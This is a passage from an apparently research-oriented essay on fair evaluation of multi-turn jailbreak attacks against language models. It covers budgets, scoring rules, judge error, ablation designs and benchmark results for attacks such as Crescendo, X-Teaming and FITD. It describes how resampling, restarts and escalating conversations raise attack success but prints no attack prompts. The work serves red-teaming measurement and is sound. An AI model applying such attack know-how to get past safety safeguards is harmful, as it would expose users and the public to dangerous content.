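But this measure reflects a target's size as well as its resistance. When Ehghaghi and colleagues moved from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion, the computation that GCG needed to break half of the requests rose 20-fold. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so much of the increase comes from running a larger model. It also resisted better, as GCG's success rate within ten steps fell from 99% to 73%. Two more objections come from He and colleagues. Outsiders can't calculate the figure for commercial models, and a single total treats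 an attacker's own computing time as interchangeable with access to the target, although a provider can restrict only the access. Ehghaghi and colleagues also note that counting operations leaves out delays, memory limits and how much of the work can run in parallel.

Target calls are the better unit to match when testing the resampling explanation, because that explanation concerns how many chances the target has to give a bad reply. A longer context doesn't give it more chances per call. Attacker calls, tokens and computation matter for a different question, whether an attack is worth the resources it uses, and a careful tester would report them next to the main result.

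### Which reply decides the score?

Even with equal budgets, the comparison is unfair if the tester scores the two sides differently. A ten-turn conversation produces ten replies to judge. Under any-turn scoring, the conversation is a success if the judge finds any of them harmful, while under final-turn scoring only the last reply counts.

Any-turn scoring is common. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, for example, count the attack on a request as successful if at least one reply within the turn limit scores four or more on a five-point harmfulness scale. Choosing between any-turn and final-turn scoring can change a result greatly. GOAT is an attack that always runs to its turn limit because it has no judge to detect success. Averaged over five targets in the HarmBench results that Feng and colleagues report in *SEMA-Auto*, its success rate is 17.6% with final-turn scoring and 63.0% if any of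 the first ten replies can count.

Feng and colleagues prefer final-turn scoring for their main results. They argue that any-turn scoring over N turns gives the attacker up to N chances, so the result should be compared with the ASR@N of a single-message attack. If the multi-turn attack scores lower, the attacker would do better to send more single messages. Without a turn limit, an attacker could continue until a reply happened to count as a success. Feng and colleagues also think an attack should be able to detect its own success, since otherwise it succeeds only by chance.

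The argument for any-turn scoring is that a later refusal doesn't undo the harm. If the chatbot names the murderer in its third reply and refuses to discuss the book in its fifth, the customer still knows the name, but final-turn scoring would record a failure. This happens often with attacks that don't detect when they have succeeded. Among conversations with at least one successful reply, Feng and colleagues found that FITD ended on an unsuccessful reply in 27% to 38% of cases, depending on the judge and the set of requests. For SEMA, an earlier attack that follows a fixed plan, the range was 11% to 31%. A developer who wants to know how often a model gives out dangerous material needs to count those earlier successes, so Feng and colleagues report a separate any-turn score.

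Both rules can be fair if the tester pairs each with the right comparison. For an any-turn score over ten replies, that comparison is ten single messages. If the attacker fixed the conversation's length in advance, a final-turn score covers only one reply, however many calls led up to it. Comparing that score with the best of ten single messages would put the conversation at a disadvantage.

However, final-turn scoring does not remove the extra chances when an attack stops at its first success. The attack may have had ten chances, and the tester scores only the last reply, which the attacker's judge has already approved. If the same judge also gives the final score, final-turn scoring produces exactly the same result as counting a success at any turn, because any successful reply would have ended the conversation.

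Deleted turns also complicate any-turn scoring. In the bookshop example, the judge could look for a success among the five replies in the finished conversation or among all ten the chatbot generated. A comparison with ten single messages should use all ten replies.

### How judge errors accumulate

Every extra reply that a judge examines is another opportunity for a mistake. Suppose the target never complies, but the judge wrongly marks 2% of its replies as harmful. After one reply, 2% of requests look broken. If the judge examines 20 replies per request and its mistakes are independent, the share with at least one false success is

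1 − 0.98^20 = 33%

A tester who compared a 20-reply attack with a single message would measure a multi-turn advantage of 31 percentage points, even though the target never produced harmful content.

A judge's errors are seldom fully independent. It may misclassify every refusal on a certain topic and score everything else correctly. In the extreme case, all its errors fall on the same 2% of requests, and the false success rate stays at 2% however many replies it scores. For 20 replies, the true rate would normally lie between 2% and the 33% expected from independent errors. The tester can measure it by running the same judge on replies that people have confirmed to be harmless.

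Giving both sides the same number of replies removes much of the distortion, but perhaps not all of it. A single direct request tends to get a clear refusal, which is easy to judge. Zhang and colleagues point out that in a conversation, the target may refuse the final request but still provide useful information earlier, or may meet only part of the harmful aim. The judge then has more borderline replies to classify and may make more mistakes.

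*ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on a multi-turn attack, argues by contrast that conversations are inherently robust to judge errors. Its attack succeeds only if at least one turn contains a severe violation, so wrongly reporting a milder one misleads the attacker but doesn't count as a success. The paper estimates that its judge wrongly reports a severe violation about 5% of the time, and that an average conversation of 4.5 turns has a 5.1% chance of a false success. But that calculation counts the severe error only once per conversation. If the judge can make it at every turn, and errors are independent, as the paper assumes, the chance is 1 − 0.95^4.5, or about 21%.

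The paper also concludes that about 95% of its reported successes are genuine, which doesn't follow even from the lower figure. Suppose an attack really breaks 100 requests out of 1,000. A false success rate of 5.1% on the other 900 would add about 46 false successes, so nearly a third of the reported successes would be wrong. That share rises as the attack's true success rate falls, so judge errors distort results most in tests of well-defended models.

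### When the attacker's judge ends the run

Many multi-turn attacks use a judge that scores each reply, often guides the next message, and ends the run once it labels a reply a success. This reduces calls to the target model, but it also means that the run ends at the judge's first false positive. If the reported result is that verdict, or another one from the same judge, no later step can correct the error.

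Some of these verdicts change when the same judge scores the same reply again. Feng and colleagues took conversations that had ended in a declared success and reran the attack's own judge on the final reply, with the same instructions and settings. The second score confirmed 83% of Crescendo's successes and 92% of X-Teaming's. Many of the reversals were large. Crescendo's judge requires a score of at least 80 out of 100, and in 71% of its reversals the new score was zero.

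The remedy is to use the internal judge to run the attack and a different judge to score the result. Franco (2026) did this in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, which tested three Anthropic models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1). A scorer inside the loop guided the attacks and decided when to stop. Five judge models from five companies then examined every apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four judged the reply harmful.

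The share of apparent successes that survived ranged from 15.5% to 93.8%, depending on the attack and the target. PAIR, which could collect up to 96 replies per request, had the two lowest shares, 15.5% on Opus 4.8 and 29.6% on Fable 5. An attack that rephrases each request persuasively without using the replies had shares of 55.2% and 54.1% on those models. This difference is consistent with more replies producing more false successes, though the attacks also differ in other ways. The highest share, 93.8%, was for TAP on Fable 5.1, where Franco used a different internal scorer than in the earlier TAP tests.

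A fresh judge helps because it examines only the replies that the first one selected. In the example with 20 replies and a 2% error rate, the internal judge wrongly flags 33% of requests. If the second judge also has a 2% error rate and makes unrelated mistakes, both will wrongly flag fewer than 1% of requests. But if the second judge accepts half of the first one's mistakes, about 17% of requests will still be wrongly counted as broken. Using models from different companies, as Franco did, makes shared mistakes less likely.

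It leaves open how strict the final judge should be. In Franco's study, four of the five judges rated between 58% and 67% of the 6,840 apparent successes harmful, while the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated only 20% harmful. Zhang and colleagues found that success rates fell when they required three judges to agree, and fell most for attacks whose own judges had been lenient. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of judge reliability in multi-turn tests, recommends recording such disagreements because they show where the scoring rules are unclear and which replies are borderline.

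Checking afterwards can also make an attack look weaker than it is. If the internal judge wrongly declares success on the fourth turn, the attack stops and the fresh judge correctly records a failure, even though the attacker might have succeeded on the sixth turn. To avoid this, a tester can let every run use its full budget and have the fresh judge score every reply. But this gives the fresh judge more chances to make an error, so the single-message attack needs the same number of replies scored.

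## Which experiments can separate the conversation from the extra attempts?

A tester can add extra tries, attacker feedback and target context one at a time to measure how much each contributes. This takes four attacks on the same requests, with the same attacker model, target, temperature and judge.

### A ladder of four attacks

In the table, B is the matched budget, the most target calls an attack may make on one request. The success rates are invented.

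| Step | Target calls | Attacker reads earlier replies | Target sees earlier turns | ASR (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One message | 1 | No | No | 10% |
| 2. Resampling | B | No | No | 40% |
| 3. Adaptive single messages | B | Yes | No | 48% |
| 4. Conversation | B | Yes | Yes | 55% |

With B = 10, the bookshop's customer would first ask once, then ask in ten new chats while ignoring the answers. Next, the customer would use ten new chats again but read each answer before writing the next message. Finally, the customer would send all ten messages in one chat.

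Adaptive single messages are the least familiar of the four. He and colleagues describe them formally in their *Fair ASR* protocol. On call b, the attacker may use every earlier reply to write the message p_b, but the target receives only that message, so its reply is y_b = T(p_b). In a conversation, the target also receives H, all the earlier messages and replies, so its reply is T(p_b | H).

In the invented results, the success rate rises 45 points, from 10% with one message to 55% with a conversation. Repetition accounts for 30 of those points, attacker feedback for 8 and target context for 7. A paper that reported only the 10% and the 55% would make the benefit of conversation look like 45 points, when it is 15 points over resampling. Extra tries would explain two-thirds of the gap, but the conversation would still be the better method.

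Published comparisons sometimes give attacks unequal numbers of attempts even when no conversation is involved. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines a test in which Huang and colleagues collected 392 replies per request with their own attack but only one with a rival, GCG. They reported success rates of 89% for their attack and 31% for GCG. The paper likens this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. GCG's search had produced 500 candidate messages per request, one at each step, but Huang and colleagues tested only the last. Trying 392 of those candidates would have been fairer.

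The ladder works only if the attacker at step 3 knows that the target has no memory and writes messages that make sense on their own. Late in a long chat about the suspects, the customer can ask "Whose alibi is false?", but in a new chat nothing would indicate which book she meant. If a tester sends each message from a conversation alone, many will fail because they make no sense, and the results will exaggerate the effect of target context.

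The gain from target context is also a net figure, because a conversation uses some of its calls for preparation. Suppose the customer uses seven turns to discuss the plot and only the last three could reveal the name. If a single message in a new chat has a 5% chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed about 40% of the time. To match that, each of the three closing messages would need a chance of about 16%. The earlier turns could therefore triple the target's chance of answering and the conversation would still do no better than resampling. The ladder measures whether a conversation is a good use of ten calls. The replay tests below address the separate question of whether earlier turns make the target more likely to comply with a particular message.

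### The missing combination

The ladder leaves out one combination, the scripted conversation. The target sees the earlier turns, but the attacker writes every message in advance and sends them in order, whatever the target answers. Suppose this attack succeeds on 42% of requests in the invented example.

| | Target sees each message alone | Target sees the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker ignores the replies | Resampling, 40% | Scripted conversation, 42% |
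| Attacker reads the replies | Adaptive single messages, 48% | Conversation, 55% |

The ladder adds feedback first, which raises the success rate by 8 points, and then context, which raises it by another 7. Adding context first is equally valid, but context then adds only 2 points and feedback adds 13. The results differ because 5 of the 15 points appear only when the attacker has both feedback and context. That could happen if a script continues unchanged after a refusal, while an attacker who reads the replies changes approach. Averaging the two orders gives 10.5 points for feedback and 4.5 for context, but it is better to report all four rates because the average doesn't show why the orders differ. The order would not have mattered if the scripted conversation had reached 47%.

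Few published attacks are scripted in this strict sense. Zhang and colleagues distinguish attacks whose messages are planned before the conversation from those whose messages are each written during it. Three of the five attacks they studied (Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker and FITD) are planned in advance, but all three revise messages or depart from the plan in response to the target's replies. A tester would have to turn those features off to get a conversation without feedback.

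The order of the steps also affects Zhang and colleagues' analysis of what makes an attack work. They began with Crescendo and tried replacing the part that writes messages, then the part that revises failed ones, and then the part that decides when to retry or restart. They kept the best version at each stage and built on it, so the effect they measured for the last part depends on the earlier choices. They present this as a controlled way to compare components and did not try every combination.

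Novikova and colleagues ran a version of the two-by-two comparison inside a conversation, with the same limit on target calls for every variant. Their attack, R³, deletes a failed exchange from the conversation but keeps a note of why it failed. In one variant, the attacker keeps no record of the deleted exchange either. A second variant differs only in giving the attacker the judge's explanation of the failure, so comparing the two isolates the effect of this kind of feedback. A third variant keeps the attacker's notes but deletes nothing, so the target's refusals stay in its context. Comparing it with the full attack isolates the effect of this kind of context. All of these variants are conversations, however, and Novikova and colleagues leave a comparison with single-message resampling at a matched budget to future work.

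### Which single message to repeat

At the resampling step, the tester must choose what to send B times. At least four choices are reasonable, and each answers a different question.

| What the tester resamples | Question about the conversation |
|---|---|
| The plain request | Does it beat persistence alone? |
| The request with random changes | Does it beat cheap, unskilled variation? |
| The best known single-turn attack | Does it add to what attackers can already do? |
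| New messages from the same attacker model | Does it help this particular attacker? |

The minimum baseline is repeated sampling of the plain request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that any new attack scored on its best of K replies should clearly outperform K replies to the plain request, and suggests Best-of-N, which randomly alters the request, as a stronger baseline. Even the plain request can be hard to beat. The paper reports that sending each of 160 requests from an earlier benchmark to Llama 2 7B 50 times at temperature 2 produced at least one success for 83% of them. In the original benchmark, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on that model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Many of the requests were also not clearly harmful, which made high scores easier to reach.

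Temperature can make this baseline much weaker or stronger. In another test on two Llama 2 models, the same authors found that a single reply succeeded about 20% of the time at nearly every temperature. But the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature, because higher temperatures gave more requests a small chance of success instead of almost none. Beyer and colleagues saw little benefit above a temperature of about 1.0 on other models, so testers probably need to find the best temperature for each target. They should then use it for both the resampled messages and the conversation.

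The strongest known single-turn attack is the right comparison for a developer who wants to know whether multi-turn attacks create additional risk. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, comes close to this by comparing conversations with single messages written by ADV-LLM, a strong single-turn attack, for the same harmful aims. But it scores one attempt on each side and counts a conversation of up to six turns as one attempt, so ADV-LLM gets only step 1 of the ladder. A fairer test would give ADV-LLM six messages against a six-turn conversation.

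A very strong single-turn comparator can also leave no room for a conversation to do better. In the *Fair ASR* tests, ReNeLLM succeeded on nearly every request within about four calls. To detect a difference, the tester would need harder requests, a better-defended target or a smaller budget. She should also choose the "best" single-turn attack on a separate set of requests, because if she tries ten attacks on the test set and keeps the winner, part of its score will be luck.

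The messages in the ladder should come from the same attacker model that conducts the conversation. If a tester resamples the plain request at step 2 and introduces a skilled attacker model at step 3, the difference between the steps includes both the attacker's skill at rewriting and what it learns from the replies. With the same model at both steps, only the feedback changes. The tester can also resample the plain request to measure the value of rewriting separately.

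Even so, the attacker might gain at step 3 only because having its earlier messages in context helps it avoid repeating them. A tester can check this by giving the attacker model its own earlier messages but not the target's replies. The attempts are then no longer independent, but the attacker still gets no information from the target, so any further gain from adding the replies is due to feedback.

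Attackers that have trained against the target make the comparison harder. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) describes an attacker that learns, by reinforcement learning, to jailbreak another AI agent. The paper compares training it to send a single message, with a larger token budget, and training it to hold a conversation of up to three turns. Peak success during training was similar, at 73.1% and 77.4% respectively. This comparison keeps the training method the same, but it doesn't match the number of target calls. The single-message attacker has also had feedback, because its training taught it how the target behaves. It uses that feedback even if it reads no replies during the test, and the test budget doesn't count the calls it made in training.

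A multi-turn attack can beat single messages from the same attacker model but lose to the best known single-turn attack. In that case, conversation helps that attacker but isn't necessary to jailbreak the target model.

### Sending the same text in one message or several

Some experiments avoid the problem of choosing a comparator by keeping the attacker's words fixed. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) wrote disguised harmful requests and sent each one both as a single message and split across several. They ran 382 tests on eight models and labelled the results by hand. The attacker's text is nearly identical in both formats and nobody adjusts it to the replies, so neither better writing nor feedback from the model can explain a difference in results between the formats.

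The number of target calls can still differ, because the target replies several times in the divided version. Its replies to the early parts are added to the context, so the target no longer receives the same input in both versions. The design also excludes most well-known multi-turn attacks. In gradual escalation, each message builds on the previous reply, so an attacker can't combine the messages into one before those replies exist. Gibbs and colleagues make this point about Crescendo.

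They also report the share of successful attacks that worked in only one format, which was as high as half for one model. Chance could produce a figure like that. Suppose every request has a 20% chance of success in either format and the tester tries each format once. Then 4% of requests will succeed in both formats and 32% in exactly one, so 89% of the successful attacks will seem to depend on the format even though none does. The figure would be lower if requests differed in difficulty or if the target's replies barely varied. To rule out chance, a tester needs several runs of each request in each format.

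### Replaying a conversation with turns removed

A replay test starts with a conversation that has already taken place and takes some of the earlier turns away. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, keep only the last k of the attacker's messages, send them unchanged in a new chat and let the target write new replies. They repeat this for each possible k. The effective horizon is the smallest k for which the new score is at least

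original score − ε

where ε is the drop in score they are willing to accept. If the last two messages of a five-turn conversation are enough, the effective horizon is 2 and the ratio to the full length is 0.4.

This measures how much of the conversation the attack needs once someone has found the right messages. It cannot show that the attacker could have skipped the earlier turns, because the attacker may have used the replies to decide what to ask next. Wei and colleagues make this distinction. On the ladder, a short horizon makes target context a less likely explanation, but repetition and attacker feedback remain possible ones. If the last message works alone, the tester can also resample it in new chats. That would be a strong single-turn attack, but a fair count of its calls would include those used to find the message.

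Luck can make the horizon look too short. Suppose a replay of a five-turn conversation has a 30% chance of reaching the original score, no matter how many of the messages the tester keeps. With four chances to find a shorter version that works, she will find at least one 76% of the time. Wei and colleagues suggest repeating the replays to get more reliable estimates.

*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) removes one turn at a time from the beginning or middle of a conversation. It leaves the other turns unchanged, including the target's original replies, and generates only a new final reply. It labels the removed turn critical if a previously successful attack now fails, and redundant if the attack still succeeds. This tests individual turns more precisely because the rest of the context stays the same. But two turns that do the same job will both look redundant, even if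 removing both would stop the attack.

Randomness can also make a useless turn look necessary. If the final message succeeds 70% of the time with or without that turn, removing it will still appear to stop the attack in 30% of cases. Both kinds of replay therefore need a control that removes nothing. The tester generates several new replies with the full history and several with the shortened one, then compares the success rates. Without the control, she is comparing new replies with a conversation selected because it succeeded, and some of that success was probably luck.

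### Restarting and repeating conversations

Another experiment begins after an attack has failed. The tester gives the attacker a fixed number of further turns and compares continuing the same conversation with starting from a shorter one. The accumulated history was helping the attack if continuing works better, and hurting it if the shorter conversation does.

Wei and colleagues gave each failed five-turn attack up to five more turns from one of three starting points: the end of the failed conversation, its highest-scoring turn with the full conversation before it, or that same turn with only as much of the earlier conversation as a replay needed to reach the same score. Comparing the last two is particularly useful because they return to the same point in the attack but keep different amounts of history.

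Finding the shortened version, however, takes additional target calls, and each replay gives the target another chance to comply. Wei and colleagues offer it as a way to choose context, not to save calls. A test of the resampling explanation would have to count those calls against the same budget. Adding a completely new conversation as a fourth starting point would also help, because an attacker can always start over. Such a test covers only requests that had not succeeded by the end of the first five turns, and these are harder than average.

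The most direct extension of the ladder is to resample whole conversations. With a budget of 100 target calls, a tester could compare ten independent ten-turn conversations with 100 single messages. Real attackers can rerun a conversation as easily as they can repeat a message. Even if one ten-turn conversation is less likely to succeed than ten single messages, ten conversations might be more likely to succeed than 100 messages, because a method that needs more calls on easy requests may work better on hard ones.

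The horizontal axis of such a comparison must show target calls. Zhang and colleagues plotted success against complete attack runs, which suits comparing two ways of generating conversations but not comparing a conversation with a single message. Five conversations of twenty turns use the same 100 calls as ten conversations of ten turns but may do better or worse, so the tester should choose the length on separate requests or show results for several lengths. Even a clear win for repeated conversations would not show whether feedback or context was responsible, so this design adds to the middle steps of the ladder but cannot replace them.

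### How precise the comparison needs to be

When the success rate is p and there are n requests, the standard error of one estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. With the usual 159 HarmBench requests and a success rate of 50%, that is about ±8 percentage points. For the difference between two such estimates, if the tester treats them as unrelated, it is about ±11.

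For the invented ladder, one run on 159 requests could therefore detect the 15-point difference between resampling and the conversation. It could not reliably detect the 8 points from feedback or the 7 from context, which are the two steps that matter most for explaining why conversations work.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons, which use the difference in score on each request instead of the difference between two averages. Suppose adaptive single messages succeed on 76 of the 159 requests and the conversation succeeds on 87, a difference of about 7 points. If 14 requests succeed only in the conversation and 3 succeed only with single messages, the margin is about ±5 points, and the difference is convincing. If 40 succeed only in the conversation and 29 only with single messages, the averages are the same, but the margin is about ±10 points, which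 is larger than the difference. Readers can't distinguish these cases using only the two success rates, which is a good reason to publish the results for each request.

Running each attack several times also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise that comes from the choice of questions from the noise in a model's answers. More runs reduce only the noise in the answers. In Wang's example of 164 programming problems and a 50% success rate, two models need to differ by 11 points for a statistically significant result in an unpaired comparison, and by 8 points in a paired one. With pairing and enough answers per problem to average out the noise, the required difference falls to 2 to 4 points. The gain may be smaller for attacks, because language models tend to find the same problems hard, while a conversation and a single message might succeed on quite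 different requests.

Miller gives a formula for planning such a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference must be at least

2.8 × √((ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K)/n)

Here K is the number of runs of each attack on each request. ω² measures how much the true difference between the attacks varies from request to request, and σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each attack's result varies from run to run. With the values from one of Miller's examples, where ω² is 1/9 and σ_A² and σ_B² are each 1/6, detecting a difference of 7 percentage points would take about 710 requests with one run of each attack, or about 230 with ten. At ten target calls per run, the ten-run design needs about 23,000 calls for each step of the ladder. That is a lot for a small research group using a commercial model, but not for the company that built the model.

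To estimate the success rate with a budget of B calls, the tester averages the results of the ten runs. If she counted a request as broken because any one of them succeeded, she would be measuring the success rate with a budget of 10B calls.

She also cannot treat ten runs on each of 159 requests as 1,590 independent results. Runs on the same request resemble each other, so the request has to remain the unit of analysis. If the requests' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, as in one of Miller's examples, treating the runs as independent would give a margin of error of about ±2.5 points, when the correct margin is about ±5. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle to paraphrased questions by resampling whole questions rather than individual paraphrases.

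A bootstrap is a convenient way to do this. The tester draws 159 requests at random from her original 159, allowing repeats, and keeps every run of every attack on each request drawn. She recalculates the results, repeats this thousands of times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the values. Miller considers this unnecessary for a simple average. It is more useful for quantities with no simple formula, such as the share of a gap that repetition explains or the budget at which a conversation overtakes resampling. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired, clustered and bootstrap comparisons in language-model tests.

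Another useful check is to run the resampling step twice and compare the two sets of results as if they came from different attacks. The true difference is zero, so a clear gap would mean that the analysis contains a mistake or that the target or the judge has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes a null test of this kind.

### Showing every budget

Testing at only one budget can favour either the conversation or resampling. A conversation that spends its first turns on preparation will probably succeed less often than resampling at three calls, but may succeed more often at twenty. The tester should therefore plot each step's success rate at every budget from 1 to B, as *Fair ASR* (He et al.) does for single-turn attacks.

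For resampling, one large set of recorded replies is enough to estimate the whole curve, because the messages are independent and their order doesn't matter. In an adaptive attack, each message depends on the replies before it, so the tester has to repeat whole runs to reduce the noise. An attacker told it has twenty turns may also plan differently from one told it has five, so cutting a twenty-turn run off after five turns could underestimate how well the attack works with a five-turn limit. The tester can check for this with a few separate runs at the shorter limit.

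### Checking which requests the conversation opens

Suppose again that resampling breaks 64 of 159 requests and the conversation breaks 87. The conversation might just be faster at breaking requests that resampling would also break with more attempts, or it might break requests on which resampling would hardly ever succeed. A developer who tests only with repeated single messages would eventually find the weaknesses in the first case but miss them in the second.

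The tester can begin by sorting the requests into four groups.

| | Resampling succeeds | Resampling fails |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation succeeds | 56 | 31 |
| Conversation fails | 8 | 64 |

The tester could send another 1,000 single messages for each of the 31 requests that only the conversation broke, which would take at most 31,000 calls. If single messages then break 28 of those requests, the conversation mainly saved time. If they break only three, the conversation succeeded on requests that this kind of message practically cannot break. Before concluding that an attacker needs a conversation, the tester should also try the best known single-turn attack on those requests.

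Some of the 31 requests that only the conversation broke will be in that group by luck, because the tester selected them for succeeding with one method and failing with the other. She should run the conversation on them again and have people check the successful replies for judge errors. She should also retest and check the eight requests that only resampling broke. If the conversation still fails on those eight, a developer needs to test with both conversation and resampling.

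### What to report

*Comparison requires valid measurement* warns that researchers often can't repair an unfair comparison afterwards unless they kept detailed records. Its authors had to run new experiments because the existing logs were not enough. Novikova and colleagues ask multi-turn studies to state their query budgets, their rules for deleting turns and their choice of judge. To test the resampling explanation, a report should include:

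- the limit on target calls per request and the average number used, counting refusals, retries, deleted turns and restarts
- what the attacker reads and what the target sees in each attack
- which single message the tester resampled, how she chose it, and the temperature on both sides
- the scoring rule, the judge, and whether the same judge also guided or stopped the attack
- the success rate at every budget for each step of the ladder, and for a scripted conversation if possible
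- the number of requests and of runs per request, with confidence intervals for the paired differences
- how many requests only the conversation broke, how many only resampling broke, and what happened with further attempts on them
- a record of every target call and verdict for each request, with harmful text removed where necessary

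## What happens to multi-turn attacks under equal budgets?

Published comparisons cover only some steps of the ladder, and the most thorough one covers only the last step, the conversation. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang et al., May 2026) tested five multi-turn attacks on the same 159 HarmBench requests, first with generous budgets based on each attack's original paper and then with the same small budget for each. It included no single-turn attack, so its results show how much these attacks depend on extra tries, but not whether any of them beats repeated single messages.

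### Five attacks on a smaller budget

All five attacks used the same attacker model, Qwen2.5 32B, and conversations of up to five turns. Under the original settings, an attack could use up to 50 interactions per request, where an interaction is one message to the target, its reply and the verdict on it. Crescendo could retry a failed turn up to ten times. X-Teaming could try ten plans, each in a new conversation, and ActorBreaker could try five. The common limit allowed ten interactions, three retries per turn and a single plan, with no restarts.

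The table shows the results on two of the four targets. The "own judge" columns use the judge that came with each attack, and the last two columns count a success only if three judges agree on it.

| Target and attack | Original settings, own judge | 10 interactions, own judge | Original settings, three judges | 10 interactions, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
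| GPT-5: Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5: ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5: FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5: X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o: Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4o: Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| GPT-4o: ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o: FITD | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
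| GPT-4o: X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |

With its own judge, X-Teaming lost 25 points on GPT-5 when the budget shrank. ActorBreaker lost 20 to 36 points on each of the four targets. Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but the margin for such a difference is about ±11 points by the usual formula for two independent rates, so chance does not explain these losses. Crescendo hardly changed. Its rate on GPT-4o rose five points on the smaller budget, probably by chance, which gives a rough idea of how much the figures vary between runs.

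Crescendo's stability doesn't prove that it uses its calls well, because this version retries a turn only after an outright refusal and stops after five turns. A conversation without refusals therefore needs five interactions whether the limit is 10 or 50. Zhang and colleagues report the limits but not the average number of interactions each attack used.

FITD and Chain of Attack may also have made more than ten target calls under the common limit, because target calls can outnumber counted interactions. FITD checks whether the target refuses its opening message, and it does this outside the framework that counts interactions. Zhang and colleagues removed the check from a later experiment for that reason, but here they only reduced the number of tries it allowed. Chain of Attack compares each reply with one that the target generates without the conversation, which takes an extra call.

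For some attacks, the judge mattered more than the budget. FITD's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when three judges had to agree. FITD's own judge seems especially lenient toward FITD. Zhang and colleagues found fewer than half as many successes when they scored the attack with Chain of Attack's judge, even though the two judges gave similar results on other attacks. But 17.6% may understate what FITD can do, because the attack stopped once its own lenient judge counted a success. All three judges are also GPT-4o with different instructions, so they may make the same mistakes.

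Equalizing budgets and judging more strictly remove some of the same successes. An equal budget lowers X-Teaming's success rate on GPT-5 by 25 points with its own judge, but by 12.5 points when three judges must agree. Stricter judging therefore rejects about half of the successes that the larger budget seemed to add, which is expected if an attack that gets more verdicts also gets more lenient ones. ActorBreaker still lost 15 points on GPT-5 and 24 on GPT-4o with three judges, so most of its dependence on the budget was real.

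Controlling for both the budget and the judges changes the ranking considerably. On GPT-5, Crescendo moves from last place to second and X-Teaming from third to first, while Chain of Attack and FITD, the original leaders, fall to third and last. The order of the top two is uncertain. X-Teaming leads Crescendo by 11 requests on GPT-5, and Crescendo leads by 7 to 12 requests on the other targets, but these differences are all within the margin of error.

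### Continuing a conversation or starting again

A later experiment in the same paper helps explain where X-Teaming's extra successes came from. Zhang and colleagues reran Crescendo and X-Teaming with a limit of 20 interactions and no restarts, and scored them with the same five-point judge. Each attack therefore has results at three budgets.

| Target | X-Teaming: 10, one plan | X-Teaming: 20, one plan | X-Teaming: 50, up to ten plans | Crescendo: 10 | Crescendo: 20 | Crescendo: 50 |
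|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.7% | 81.8% | 87.9% | 79.3% | 78.6% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 31.8% | 32.7% | 56.6% | 24.8% | 25.2% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 69.2% | 74.2% | 89.9% | 73.0% | 68.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.3% | 47.8% | 76.6% | 57.9% | 57.9% | 61.0% |

Doubling X-Teaming's call limit from 10 to 20 while keeping it to one plan added about 5 points on average. Raising the limit to 50 and allowing up to ten plans added another 19, but that step changed both the number of calls and the freedom to restart. Crescendo, which never restarts, gained nothing from a higher limit, although it may have left much of its budget unused. The most likely explanation is that X-Teaming gained mainly by starting over, which is much like resampling except that each new try is a whole conversation.

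Starting over may have mattered more than using a new plan each time. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running two versions of an attack up to 15 times on each request, stopping once a run succeeded. One version followed X-Teaming and used a different plan, written in advance, for every run. The other used Crescendo's single fixed strategy, with the attacker model at a temperature of 1.2 so that its runs varied. Both versions used X-Teaming's rules for revising messages and deciding when to move on. The fixed strategy had most of its successes in the first few runs, while the planned strategies improved more gradually, but both reached similar success rates by the end.

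Using separate plans also added little variety beyond the random variation from repeating one fixed strategy. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical meaning, opening messages from different runs against GPT-4o averaged 0.77 with separate plans and 0.81 with the fixed strategy. Over whole conversations, the averages were 0.81 and 0.82. These small gaps favour the resampling explanation for differences between multi-turn attacks, but they don't settle whether repeating a conversation works better than repeating a single message.

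Extra tries don't fully explain why some attacks succeed more often, because success rates still differ widely among attacks with the same limit. Zhang and colleagues combined Crescendo's way of writing messages with X-Teaming's rules for revising and retrying them. With each attack limited to 20 interactions, the combination beat both Crescendo and X-Teaming on 19 of 21 targets. On Llama 4 Scout, it succeeded on 89.9% of requests, against 64.8% for Crescendo and 59.8% for X-Teaming, differences far outside the margin of error. The exceptions were two Claude models, on which Crescendo alone did better. Some of the gain over Crescendo may come from using more of the 20 interactions, since X-Teaming's rules move to the next turn only when the score improves.

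### Single messages with a similar number of calls

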